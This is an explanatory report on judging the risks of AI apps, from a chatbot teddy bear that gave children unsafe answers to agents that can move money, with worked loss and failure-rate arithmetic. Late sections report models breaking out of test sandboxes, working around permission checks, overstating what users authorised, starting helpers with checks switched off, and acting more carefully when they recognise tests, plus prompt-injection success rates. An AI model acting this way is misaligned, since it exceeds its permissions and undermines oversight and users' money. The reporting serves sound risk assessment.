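Most likely, both companies' safeguards failed. A general model generated responses that no toy should give, and FoloToy sold it to families without an effective safeguard of its own. FoloToy had the better chance to prevent the harm, because only FoloToy knew exactly what it was selling and could test the finished bear before anyone bought it.

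### Suspension and return to sale

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Within about a week, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, as OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports. FoloToy also stopped selling Kumma for a time. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* stresses that no regulator required the pause and calls it "a choice".

The bear was back on sale by 28 November, according to an AFP story in Malay Mail (2025). FoloToy said it had carried out a safety audit, tightened its rules on content and topics, and added safeguards to the cloud software that controls its toys. It also said users can't change these protections.

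PIRG then retested the bear. By December it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy quotes PIRG as calling the bear "better behaved" and treats this as proof that its new safeguards work.

The improvement seems real, but its cause is uncertain. If Kumma was still running on GPT-4o, the new safeguards probably caused it, and FoloToy could have prevented the first version's failures. If FoloToy also changed the model, the retest can't separate the effects of the two changes.

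### Which model Kumma used afterwards

Public accounts disagree about which model the bear used after it returned to sale. Gizmodo found at the time that FoloToy's website still described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". Futurism reported at about the same time that the new default model was unclear, and that neither FoloToy nor OpenAI had answered its questions. In another article, Landymore found OpenAI's models among the options on the website where owners choose a model, and concluded that the suspension seemed to be over. FoloToy avoided the question in December by stating that its toys don't rely on any single model provider by default.

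In March 2026, FoloToy was advertising access to GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. At least one of these statements was wrong or incomplete.

Landymore sets out three explanations: FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which need no account. The third would still make the advertisement false, because GPT-5.1 isn't an open-weight model. FoloToy could also have bought access from an unofficial reseller, like the ones the CISPA researchers audited. In that case, OpenAI could truthfully say it had cut FoloToy off, and FoloToy might believe it was selling GPT-5.1.

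The model that Kumma used after November 2025 remains unknown, because the website's claim and the menu of options show only what FoloToy advertised. The original model is also in slight doubt. PIRG's November report and FoloToy's product page at the time both name GPT-4o, but the December article on PIRG's retest names GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. The November report is the better source because the testers had the bear and its settings in front of them.

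OpenAI's account records or FoloToy's invoices could settle most of this. Without them, a parent can't tell whether any particular model's safety tests apply to the bear. The children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) complained in an open letter that toy companies disclose too little about their models.

### What developers ask before granting access

OpenAI had to grant FoloToy access before it could suspend the company. In March 2026, PIRG reported on what five model developers ask a new customer before they let it build a product. Da Costa writes in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG's testers applied under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

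Even with that name on the form, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the product, only for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. The testers then used three of the five platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

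The developers set stricter limits for their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13, and Anthropic bars anyone under 18. Their rules for other companies' products differ. OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models, provided they keep minors safe. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys online whose makers claimed they ran on Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, but the toymakers evidently saw little risk in making them.

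PIRG's trial measured only the first check. The simulated bears never went on sale, so the trial doesn't show whether a developer would later have noticed a real bear from its traffic. OpenAI says it runs automated checks on its service and acts against companies that break its rules. A question on a form is also a weak barrier, because a careless or dishonest app maker can answer falsely. But the question takes almost no effort to ask, and the answers would give the developer a list of products to test first. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore she would want at least such a list if she ran an AI company.

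Easy sign-up lets a small firm build a recipe app or a homework helper in an afternoon, and a full review of every applicant would be slow, expensive and mostly pointless. The case for a review is much stronger when a product is for children or can move money. The model's developer could ask every applicant about those two uses and inspect only the ones who say yes.

### A failure that no model caused

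Chat & Ask AI, an app from the Turkish company Codeway, lets people talk to models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that a security researcher could read the app's users' stored conversations. Codeway kept them in Firebase, a Google service that many app makers use to store data, and had set the access rules so loosely that outsiders could get in.

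The researcher said the database exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and examined a sample of roughly a million messages from about 60,000 of those users. The sample is good evidence that the database was open and held real conversations. The researcher is the only source for the totals, but they are at least plausible, since they imply about 12 messages per user and the sample had about 17. The sample can't show whether anyone else had copied the data earlier.

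None of the models was at fault, since strangers could have read the conversations even if every answer had been perfect. Running the same prompts on the bare model and in the app would not have found the problem, and neither would reading a system card, which covers the model and not the app maker's database. An assessor has to check storage separately, by asking what the app keeps, for how long, who can read it, and whether an independent security tester has tried to break in. A money app that made the same mistake could expose balances and payments along with the conversations.

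### What the developer's terms can and cannot secure

A model developer's usage terms let it cut off an app maker, even after the app maker's product is on sale. A toy like the Kumma bear gets its replies over the internet, so if the developer withdraws the model, bears already sold lose it too. The terms also let a developer demand changes before it restores access, although OpenAI never disclosed what it asked of FoloToy.

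OpenAI acted against Kumma only after PIRG, a consumer group, had published its findings. OpenAI says it monitors activity on its services, but there is no sign that this monitoring led it to act against the bear earlier. It also offers app makers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toymakers have to use them, or whether they do. Requiring an app maker to keep children safe does little by itself to make the company build a working filter.

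A suspension also covers only one developer's models. Kumma's owners could already choose Mistral Large, so FoloToy could have kept selling the bear without OpenAI. OpenAI's terms didn't apply to the match-lighting instructions. An app maker that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need an account that could be suspended. Terms can require careful handling of data, but the model developer can't inspect an app maker's database and would probably learn of a leak from the news.

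The same kinds of failure still occurred a year after the Kumma report. For its 2026 report, PIRG tested seven chatbot toys, and two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and explained where dangerous objects might be kept. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters weakened in longer conversations, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

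Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the tested toys, and California prepared to pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). On 3 December, Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon was removing many more and introducing strict safety checks for new ones. A shop can insist on tests of the finished toy, with its model, instructions and filters working together, and refuse to stock a toy that fails, whichever model it uses.

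## List what the app can do with money and accounts

The most a failure can cost depends on which accounts and cards the app can use, regardless of which company caused the failure. An assessor therefore needs a list of every such account and card, what the app can do with each, and what would stop it. The assessor can find these details in the app's permissions page, the card settings and the bank's list of connected apps.

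### Forms of access

| Form of access | What the user sees when granting it | How to revoke it | Largest direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | A box for the bank username and password, perhaps a request for a login code | Change the password and end any open sessions | Everything the user could move online, including the overdraft |
| Token with limited scope | A login at the bank and a consent screen listing accounts and data | Disconnect in the app, at the connector or at the bank | None if read-only, otherwise the payment limit attached to the token |
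| Stored card | A form for the card details or a "save this card" box | Delete the card from the app or, more safely, have the bank replace it | The credit limit, or a debit card's balance and overdraft |
| Virtual card with a cap | A set-up screen with a spending limit | Delete the virtual card | The cap, for every period until someone notices |
| Single-use card number | The item and the total, with a request for approval | Nothing to revoke after the payment | The approved amount |
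| Wallet the agent controls | A request to add money | Disconnect the agent and withdraw what is left | The balance, plus any automatic top-ups |

A shared password gives the agent the widest access, because its login looks like an ordinary one to the bank. Even if the user only wants a list of subscriptions, the agent can do almost anything the user can on the site, such as add a payee or raise a limit. *Scoop*, an Axios report by Madison Mills (2026), cites unnamed sources who say that some agents in US accounts appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. Many banks can't tell whether the customer directed an agent. The sources did not say how many agents did this, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

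Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that a particular agent might try to log in to Schwab's site 30 to 50 times in a typical week, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). That is very few for such a large broker, but the figure includes only the attempts that Schwab recognised.

A token is a string of characters that the bank or connector gives the app in place of the user's password. Its scope is the list of what the app may do with it. The bank can cancel the token without affecting the user's own login. If the scope covers only reading, the bank will refuse a transfer no matter what the model writes.

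AI agents built with Sierra's customer-service software can now ask users to connect a bank account in the middle of a chat, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026). Someone who came to ask about refinancing a loan may agree just to get the answer.

MoonPay's PayBox is a wallet that the agent controls. A Claude user finds it in the Connectors menu and adds money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. Fortune (2026) compares the result to an agent "carrying a purse of money". The agent can lose the money in the wallet but can't reach the account it came from, unless the user has switched on automatic top-ups.

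### From advice to action in one chat box

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change consumer finance. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, describes five roles that a human can have as an AI system does more of the work. Each name refers to the human, so a "consultant" is a user whom the AI consults. A money app could take its user through all five in the same chat box:

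| Role of the user | What the app does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Explains the terms of a savings account | None |
| Collaborator | Works out with the user how much she can spare | Figures she types in, or her balances |
| Consultant | Draws up a savings plan and asks which bills to allow for | Balances and transactions |
| Approver | Prepares a £400 transfer and waits for her to agree | Power to make transfers |
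| Observer | Moves spare cash every Friday and keeps a log | Power to make transfers |

The app first needs the power to move money when the user becomes an approver. Changing the user's role from approver to observer may then require only a different setting, with no new access. The Mills Review expects consent to change in the same way, with consumers setting limits in advance instead of approving each step. An assessor should therefore record everything the app's access allows it to do, even if the user currently approves every action.

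In September 2026, Robinhood, a US broker, began offering trading agents that run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock", or set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions are met. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that customers approve each order by default, but can let the agent trade alone from a separate account that they fund. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, instead describes confirmation as something that users can opt for. The difference matters because many people never change a default. An assessor can find out which report is right by opening a new account.

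Roberts also reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their agents, and that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. That is almost 200 a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades. Even if only a tenth were trades, few people would carefully read 20 approval screens a day.

### ChatGPT's bank connection and its rivals

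OpenAI launched bank connections in ChatGPT on 15 May 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan, and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. Users open the Finances page, or type "@Finances, connect my accounts", and link each account through Plaid. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts. It can't see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Quartz (2026) also reported at launch that access was read-only and ChatGPT could not move money.

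When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any figures that came up in a conversation stay in the chat history until the user deletes that conversation. ChatGPT can also save "financial memories", such as a savings goal or a loan from the user's parents. The user can delete these memories from the Finances page. OpenAI may train its models on these conversations if the user's general ChatGPT setting allows it.

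The bank connection still seems to be read-only, but ChatGPT can now spend money in another way. On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for adult Pro subscribers in the US. Despite its name, it works through the user's own card and isn't a purse like PayBox. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains the steps:

1. The user adds a card once.
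2. OpenAI's agents, called dots, find something to buy.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
4. The card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the token, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real card details.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. But OpenAI expects users eventually to let the agent make purchases on its own, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, while they only observe. A Pro subscriber can already let ChatGPT read her current account and charge her card, so an assessor who sees that the bank connection is read-only still has to check whether ChatGPT can charge a card.

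Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, added a Plaid connection for bank, card and brokerage accounts one day before OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*. PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant's Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026) reports that Instinct, another AI assistant, gained read-only access through Plaid in November. But Instinct can act in other ways. Cohen cites a financial adviser who said it automatically booked him an Uber to fit his flight.

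Robinhood allows the most, because since May its customers have been able to connect outside agents that trade shares and make card purchases without approval for each one. Schwab's ban on moving money doesn't cover trading, and Wurster says some clients trade through AI models that connect on the broker's terms. The ban prevents an agent from sending money to a stranger, but an agent that can trade could still sell good investments at a bad time.

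### Why read-only access still carries risk

A read-only app can't take money, but its advice can still lose the user money. If it overlooks her rent and tells her she can spare £400, she may transfer the money herself. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to evaluate ChatGPT's answers, and the default model scored 79 out of 100 on the resulting test. The score combines the quality of answers with their accuracy, so it doesn't show what share of answers were wrong or how often the mistakes were serious. Bad advice can also lose a user more than the balance of any connected account. Someone with £6,000 in the bank could take on a mortgage she can't afford, though she would have time to ask someone else first.

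The data itself is valuable to criminals. Bank transactions can show where someone works, what rent she pays and when she is on holiday. A fraudster who could recite her last three payments would sound much like her bank. The data might leak from a badly secured database, as in the Chat & Ask AI case. Prompt injection might also trick the agent into sending her balances to a stranger, and that risk is greater if the app can also browse the web or send messages.

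The Next Web raises a conflict of interest. ChatGPT shows ads and, unlike a human financial adviser, isn't legally required to act in the user's best interest. OpenAI says it doesn't build audience segments from users' conversations. But advertisers pay OpenAI per click, so it can still earn more when users shop than when they save.

The app's access can also expand later. OpenAI says in its launch post that it wants ChatGPT to help users act, for instance by taking them from a credit card recommendation to a submitted application. A user who connected her accounts to see a spending chart may find a year later that the app also offers to help her apply for a credit card.

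### Working out the largest loss

The largest loss is the most that the app's access allows, however unlikely that outcome is. Suppose one agent has a virtual card with a cap of £200 a month, and another can make transfers from a current account that holds £6,000 and has a £3,000 overdraft. For either agent, the largest loss L is

L = the smaller of M and c × n

where M is all the money the agent can reach, c is the cap for each period, and n is the number of periods in which the agent can spend before someone stops it.

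For the card, M is the credit limit, which might be £5,000. If the user notices the problem within the first month, n is 1 and she can lose £200. If she doesn't check for six months, she can lose £1,200. If the cap resets on the first of the month, the agent could spend £400 in two days, with £200 on 31 January and £200 on 1 February.

The second agent has no cap, so the largest loss is everything it can reach:

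£6,000 + £3,000 = £9,000

That £9,000 is 45 times the card's monthly cap, and it could all leave the account in one afternoon unless the bank has its own transfer limit. The last £3,000 comes from the overdraft, which would add about £85 in interest in the first month if it charges 40% a year. If wages of £2,000 arrive before the user notices, the agent can take those too, raising the total to £11,000.

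This calculation doesn't depend on which model the app runs on, so the answer stays the same if the app maker switches models. It doesn't account for how much of the loss the user would get back.

### Which controls reduce it

The table applies some common controls, one at a time, to the agent that can reach £9,000.

| Control | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Confirmation screen before each transfer | £9,000, if the user approves a bad transfer |
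| Alert after each transfer | £9,000, because the first transfer can take everything |
| No use of the overdraft | £6,000 |
| Cap of £100 a day, with a user who checks once a week | £700 |
| Separate account holding £300, with no overdraft | £300 |
| 24-hour delay on each transfer | Nothing if the user cancels in time, otherwise £9,000 |
| Transfers only to the user's own savings account | No money lost outright, but up to £9,000 in the wrong place, plus overdraft interest and any charge for a missed bill |

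A spending cap works only if the bank, the card company or the app's ordinary code enforces it, so telling the model "never spend more than £200" is not enough. The cap also fails if the agent can change it, and an agent with the user's password might be able to. Robinhood's card for agents is better designed in this respect. According to Quartz (2026), only the user controls the spending limit, and the virtual card doesn't give the agent access to the rest of the account.

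Caps also add up across agents. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* page offers a virtual card "for any AI agent", and a user who gives five agents cards with £200 monthly caps can lose £1,000 a month. Robinhood also warns holders of its Platinum Card that their balance can sometimes exceed the credit limit despite its protections. That is a reason to test an agent's cap with a small purchase that should fail, although the warning isn't about agent caps.

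Alerts are easy to mistake for approvals, and accounts differ on which one Robinhood offers for purchases above a chosen amount. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* reports that users can require approval for these purchases. Fortune (2026) describes a notification, which would not by itself stop the purchase. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* help page lists only two settings, a monthly limit and approval of each purchase. Robinhood's launch announcement said that agents would show customers a preview of a trade "when appropriate" (Robinhood, 2026), but a preview offers little protection if the agent decides when to show one.

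Approval screens have some value because an attentive user will catch many mistakes, and with ChatGPT Wallet the agent has no card number to pay with until she approves. Approval protects her more if the payment has to match what she saw. Instant Checkout, an earlier shopping feature in ChatGPT, used tokens that worked only for a specific merchant and amount, according to Fintech News Singapore. With such a token, an agent approved to buy a £90 pair of shoes can't spend £900 or pay someone else. Under OpenAI's partnership with Visa, each token is also tied to one agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

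The weak point of an approval step is the person approving. The Mills Review warns that human oversight can fail when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or trust the model's output too readily. All three could happen when someone sees "Move £400 to savings?" for the tenth time, on a screen that doesn't mention tomorrow's rent. A fingerprint check confirms who approved the transfer, but not that they thought about it. The screen would be more useful if it showed the balance after the next week's bills and appeared only for large or unusual payments.

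Stronger controls make an agent less useful. Robinhood advertises its card for booking restaurant tables as soon as they come free and for buying trainers when the price drops, and a 24-hour delay would defeat both purposes. A list of approved payees would rule out most shopping. The Mills Review expects firms to automate more of the routine, easily reversed tasks and to keep stronger controls for high-value actions and those that matter more to the customer. For shopping, a small spending cap with no delay makes sense. An agent that only moves savings needs only one approved payee, and a day's delay would rarely cost the user more than a few pence in interest.

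Visa and OpenAI said in June that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approval (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026). If OpenAI later drops the check on every purchase, the caps and merchant restrictions will determine the most a user can lose, so the limits the app suggests when the user first adds a card will matter a lot.

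## Estimate how often rare, costly failures happen

An agent that can lose £9,000 might do so once a year or once a century, and its permissions don't show which. App makers rarely publish a failure rate, so an assessor has to estimate one from the maker's records, tests of the app and published results for the underlying model.

### The arithmetic of a rare failure

Suppose an agent makes one costly failure per 10,000 actions, and a user gives it five actions a day. These are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. If p is the chance that one action fails and n is the number of actions, the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is

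(1 − p)ⁿ

In a 30-day month n is 150, so the chance of a clean month is 0.9999¹⁵⁰, or 98.5%.

| Period | Actions | Chance of at least one costly failure |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 | 0.05% |
| 30 days | 150 | 1.5% |
| One year | 1,825 | 17% |
| Five years | 9,125 | 60% |

If 100 reviewers each tried this app for a month, 98 or 99 of them would probably see no costly failure and could honestly recommend it. At the same rate, a million users would experience about 182,500 costly failures a year.

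If each failure costs £2,000, the expected loss per user is

1,825 × 1/10,000 × £2,000 = £365 a year

The £365 is an average. About 83% of users lose nothing in a given year, and the rest lose at least £2,000. The average is still useful for comparing the risk with the benefit. An agent that moves £6,000 of idle cash into an account paying 4% earns the user £240 a year, which on these figures is less than the expected loss. At one failure per 100,000 actions, the expected loss would fall to £36.50 and the agent would look worthwhile, at least for someone who could cope with losing £2,000.

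### What a clean test shows

A tester who runs an agent 300 times without a failure has learned less than it seems. The rule of three is a quick way to work out how much: after n independent trials with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean run became a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

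The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, so the trials show only that the rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of 1%, the user with five actions a day would suffer about 18 costly failures a year, and few people would keep such an app. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure in those 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

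One user would need more than 16 years to carry out 30,000 actions. An app maker with a million such users reaches that number in about nine minutes, so it could estimate the failure rate from its records far better than any outside test could, provided it notices the failures. A transfer that leaves the rent unpaid looks like a success in the app's logs, because the money arrived where the agent sent it. An assessor who gets a failure rate from an app maker should therefore ask how the company counts failures. Counting transfers that users reverse within a day or two, and overdraft charges soon after a transfer, would catch many failures that complaints alone miss.

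Testers can also simulate the trials by creating 30,000 fictional accounts, letting the agent move money in each, and having ordinary software check whether enough is left for the next week's bills. At a penny per run, the test would cost £300. The result is less reliable if the fictional accounts don't resemble real ones.

### When failures are not independent

These calculations assume that every action has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before. Real failures often don't work like that.

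Some users are much more exposed to failures than others. Suppose the agent fails only for the 1% of users who pay their rent from a second account, and that it fails on 1% of their actions. The average is still one failure per 10,000 actions, or 182,500 failures a year among a million users. But 99% of users never see a failure, while the rest get about 18 a year each. The 17% in the table is therefore far too high for the first group and far too low for the second.

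Mistakes also repeat. If an agent that moves a user's spare cash every Friday overlooks a bill, it may overlook the same bill every week until she notices. A bank holiday can shift everyone's payment dates at once. And an attacker trying to trick the agent will keep using whichever wording works, so the past success rate of attacks is a poor guide to whether the next one will succeed.

Tests have the same problem. Testing the agent on one ordinary payday 300 times is closer to a single trial than to 300, because the agent might handle that payday perfectly and still fail whenever a month has five Fridays. The tester needs to vary the dates, balances and bills.

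A more efficient approach is to split the failure rate into two parts:

failure rate = how often a risky situation arises × how often the agent fails in it

For example, suppose the rent falls due the day after 1 in 200 transfers, and the agent gets 2% of those transfers wrong. The failure rate from this cause is 1/200 × 2/100, or 1 in 10,000. The app maker can get the first number from its transaction records. A few hundred trials are enough to estimate the second roughly, since 300 trials would produce about six failures. The tester repeats this for each risky situation and adds up the results. The total will probably be too low because it leaves out situations the tester didn't think of.

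### How much the choice of model matters

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions in areas such as business, health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. In October and November 2026, the company reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the last two at their maximum effort settings. Guessing also matters in money management, although a factual quiz doesn't test that. An agent that can't tell whether this month's rent has been paid should ask the user, and a model that tends to guess may be less likely to ask.

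Results can depend on the effort setting as well as the model. The benchmark's page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, while in October the company reported 11% for the same model on high effort. An app maker that named the model but not the effort setting would leave out this nearly threefold difference.

A model with a high overall score may still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with a net score of 67 because it answers so many questions correctly (79%). If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Fable got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. An app maker whose users ask about obscure tax rules might prefer a model that answers fewer questions correctly but more often declines to answer instead of guessing.

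Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for an earlier Astra model first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% about two hours later. The post's figure for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. The 2% and the 59% from Artificial Analysis come from different model versions and tests, so they don't contradict each other. But if an app maker advertised "a 2% hallucination rate" without naming the test, its customers couldn't use the number.

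For agents, a more relevant test is whether the model stays within its permissions. Anthropic put several of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Access to Mythos is restricted, but the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Two apps with the same screens and permissions could therefore differ more than tenfold on this measure because one runs on an older model.

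### Why stress-test rates are not rates in ordinary use

Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the 39% is how often Mythos 5 misused credentials when it had the opportunity, not how often it would do so in everyday tasks. To estimate the everyday rate, the calculation above also needs the share of everyday tasks that present such an opportunity, which is missing. If that share were 1 in 5,000 (an invented figure), Mythos 5 would misuse credentials in about 1 task in 13,000 and Mythos 5.2 in about 1 in 160,000.

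Monitoring of real work gives a more direct estimate. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In some other cases, the model started helper agents with the permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own, but an agent that overstated a user's permission to make a payment could still cost her money.

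A rate below 0.01% means fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions, but a completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need many of them to finish one task. If a task took 50 completions, the rate could be as high as 1 task in 200. The measured rate also excludes any failures that monitoring missed.

A failure rate can vary by a factor of thousands depending on what is counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four serious cases, or 1 in 120 million. The smaller set is a better guide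 to how often the model does this when it can, because it probably had no opportunity in most of the 481 million transcripts.

All four cases happened in tests built by one outside partner, and the same kind of configuration mistake had connected each model to the internet, so they are more like one failure with four victims than four independent failures. The first scan also missed some relevant transcripts, including the one with the fourth case, so even a company with full access to its own records can undercount. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released products have extra safeguards. That seems right for a savings app, so the incidents don't help estimate how often such an app would overdraw an account.

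Tests can also understate the real failure rate, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may be more careful when they do. Anthropic's reviewers looked at the models' internal workings and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little idea of how this awareness changes a model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Someone testing a money app can reduce the problem by making the fictional accounts look real, with odd amounts, abbreviated shop names and the occasional refund.

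### Experiments with shopping agents

Researchers have studied shopping agents in more detail than agents that move savings. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). In each trial, the agent saw eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four, and had to buy one for a typical person. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure how much each affected the agent's choice. They ran between 3,700 and 4,000 trials on each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

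Each trial in a separate set had one right answer. In some, the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 28.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash never failed. In others, one product was slightly cheaper than its otherwise identical rivals, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 9% of trials. With a discount of only 1%, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed more than 63% of the time. Models made fewer mistakes when the difference in price or rating was larger, and newer models made fewer than older ones.

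A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a typical product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, which is a problem for app makers because standing instructions are their main tool for correcting a model.

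Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI system the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In a quarter of cases, the product's share of purchases rose significantly, in one case by 23.6 percentage points. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

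*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared agents with people and found that ratings, prices and persuasive nudges swayed the agents far more. The most extreme model, OpenAI's o4 Mini, had a bias of 81 percentage points towards the higher-rated product. Customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality, so an agent that consistently follows them can still make poor purchases.

These experiments measured small, frequent errors rather than rare, costly ones, and they used models from 2025 and a simplified shop without product pages. Still, an agent that overpays by £3 on each of 100 purchases a year costs its user £300, and no fraud alert will catch it. The differences between models matter more for a money app, because error rates for the same request on the same screen ranged from zero to 72% depending on the model.

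Artificial Analysis lists a benchmark called τ³-Banking, which tests whether customer-support agents can search a large set of documents and carry out multi-step banking tasks. A good score would be reassuring, but support agents work from written rules, and a user who asks an app to move her "spare cash" hasn't given it any rules for deciding what counts as spare.

### How often hidden text diverts an agent

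Prompt injection, the hidden-text attack on agents that browse the web, succeeds much less often than it used to. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, covers a 19-scenario test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 but only 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that in a different Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

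The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. By the rule of three, this shows only that attacks probably succeed in fewer than 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result may not apply to a wrapper, which uses the model but may lack the safeguards in Anthropic's software.

Most web pages contain no attack, so an ordinary user's risk per page is far lower than any of these rates. But attackers can put their text on a page that thousands of agents will visit, so even a 0.1% success rate may make the attack worthwhile.

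### When many apps fail together

An attack or innocent mistake that makes one app fail may do the same to other apps that use the same model. The AI Agent Index found that most well-known agents depend on just three families of models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,859 smaller apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software. Many of the apps relied on the same popular models and software libraries, and 42.8% of the models were built on other models. The researchers warn that a flaw in one component could spread to everything that depends on it. They mapped these dependencies and collected reports of problems, but did not measure how often apps failed together. Their map is also incomplete, because only about half of the apps named their models.

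A backup app can be much less useful if it runs on the same model as the first. Suppose two apps each fail on 1 request in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same request only once in 100 million. If every failure comes from a weakness in the model they share, both will fail once in 10,000, and the second app adds no protection. Most real pairs will fall in between, because one app's spending cap or filter may catch a failure that the other's misses. A user who divides her savings between two apps to be safe should at least check that they run on different models.

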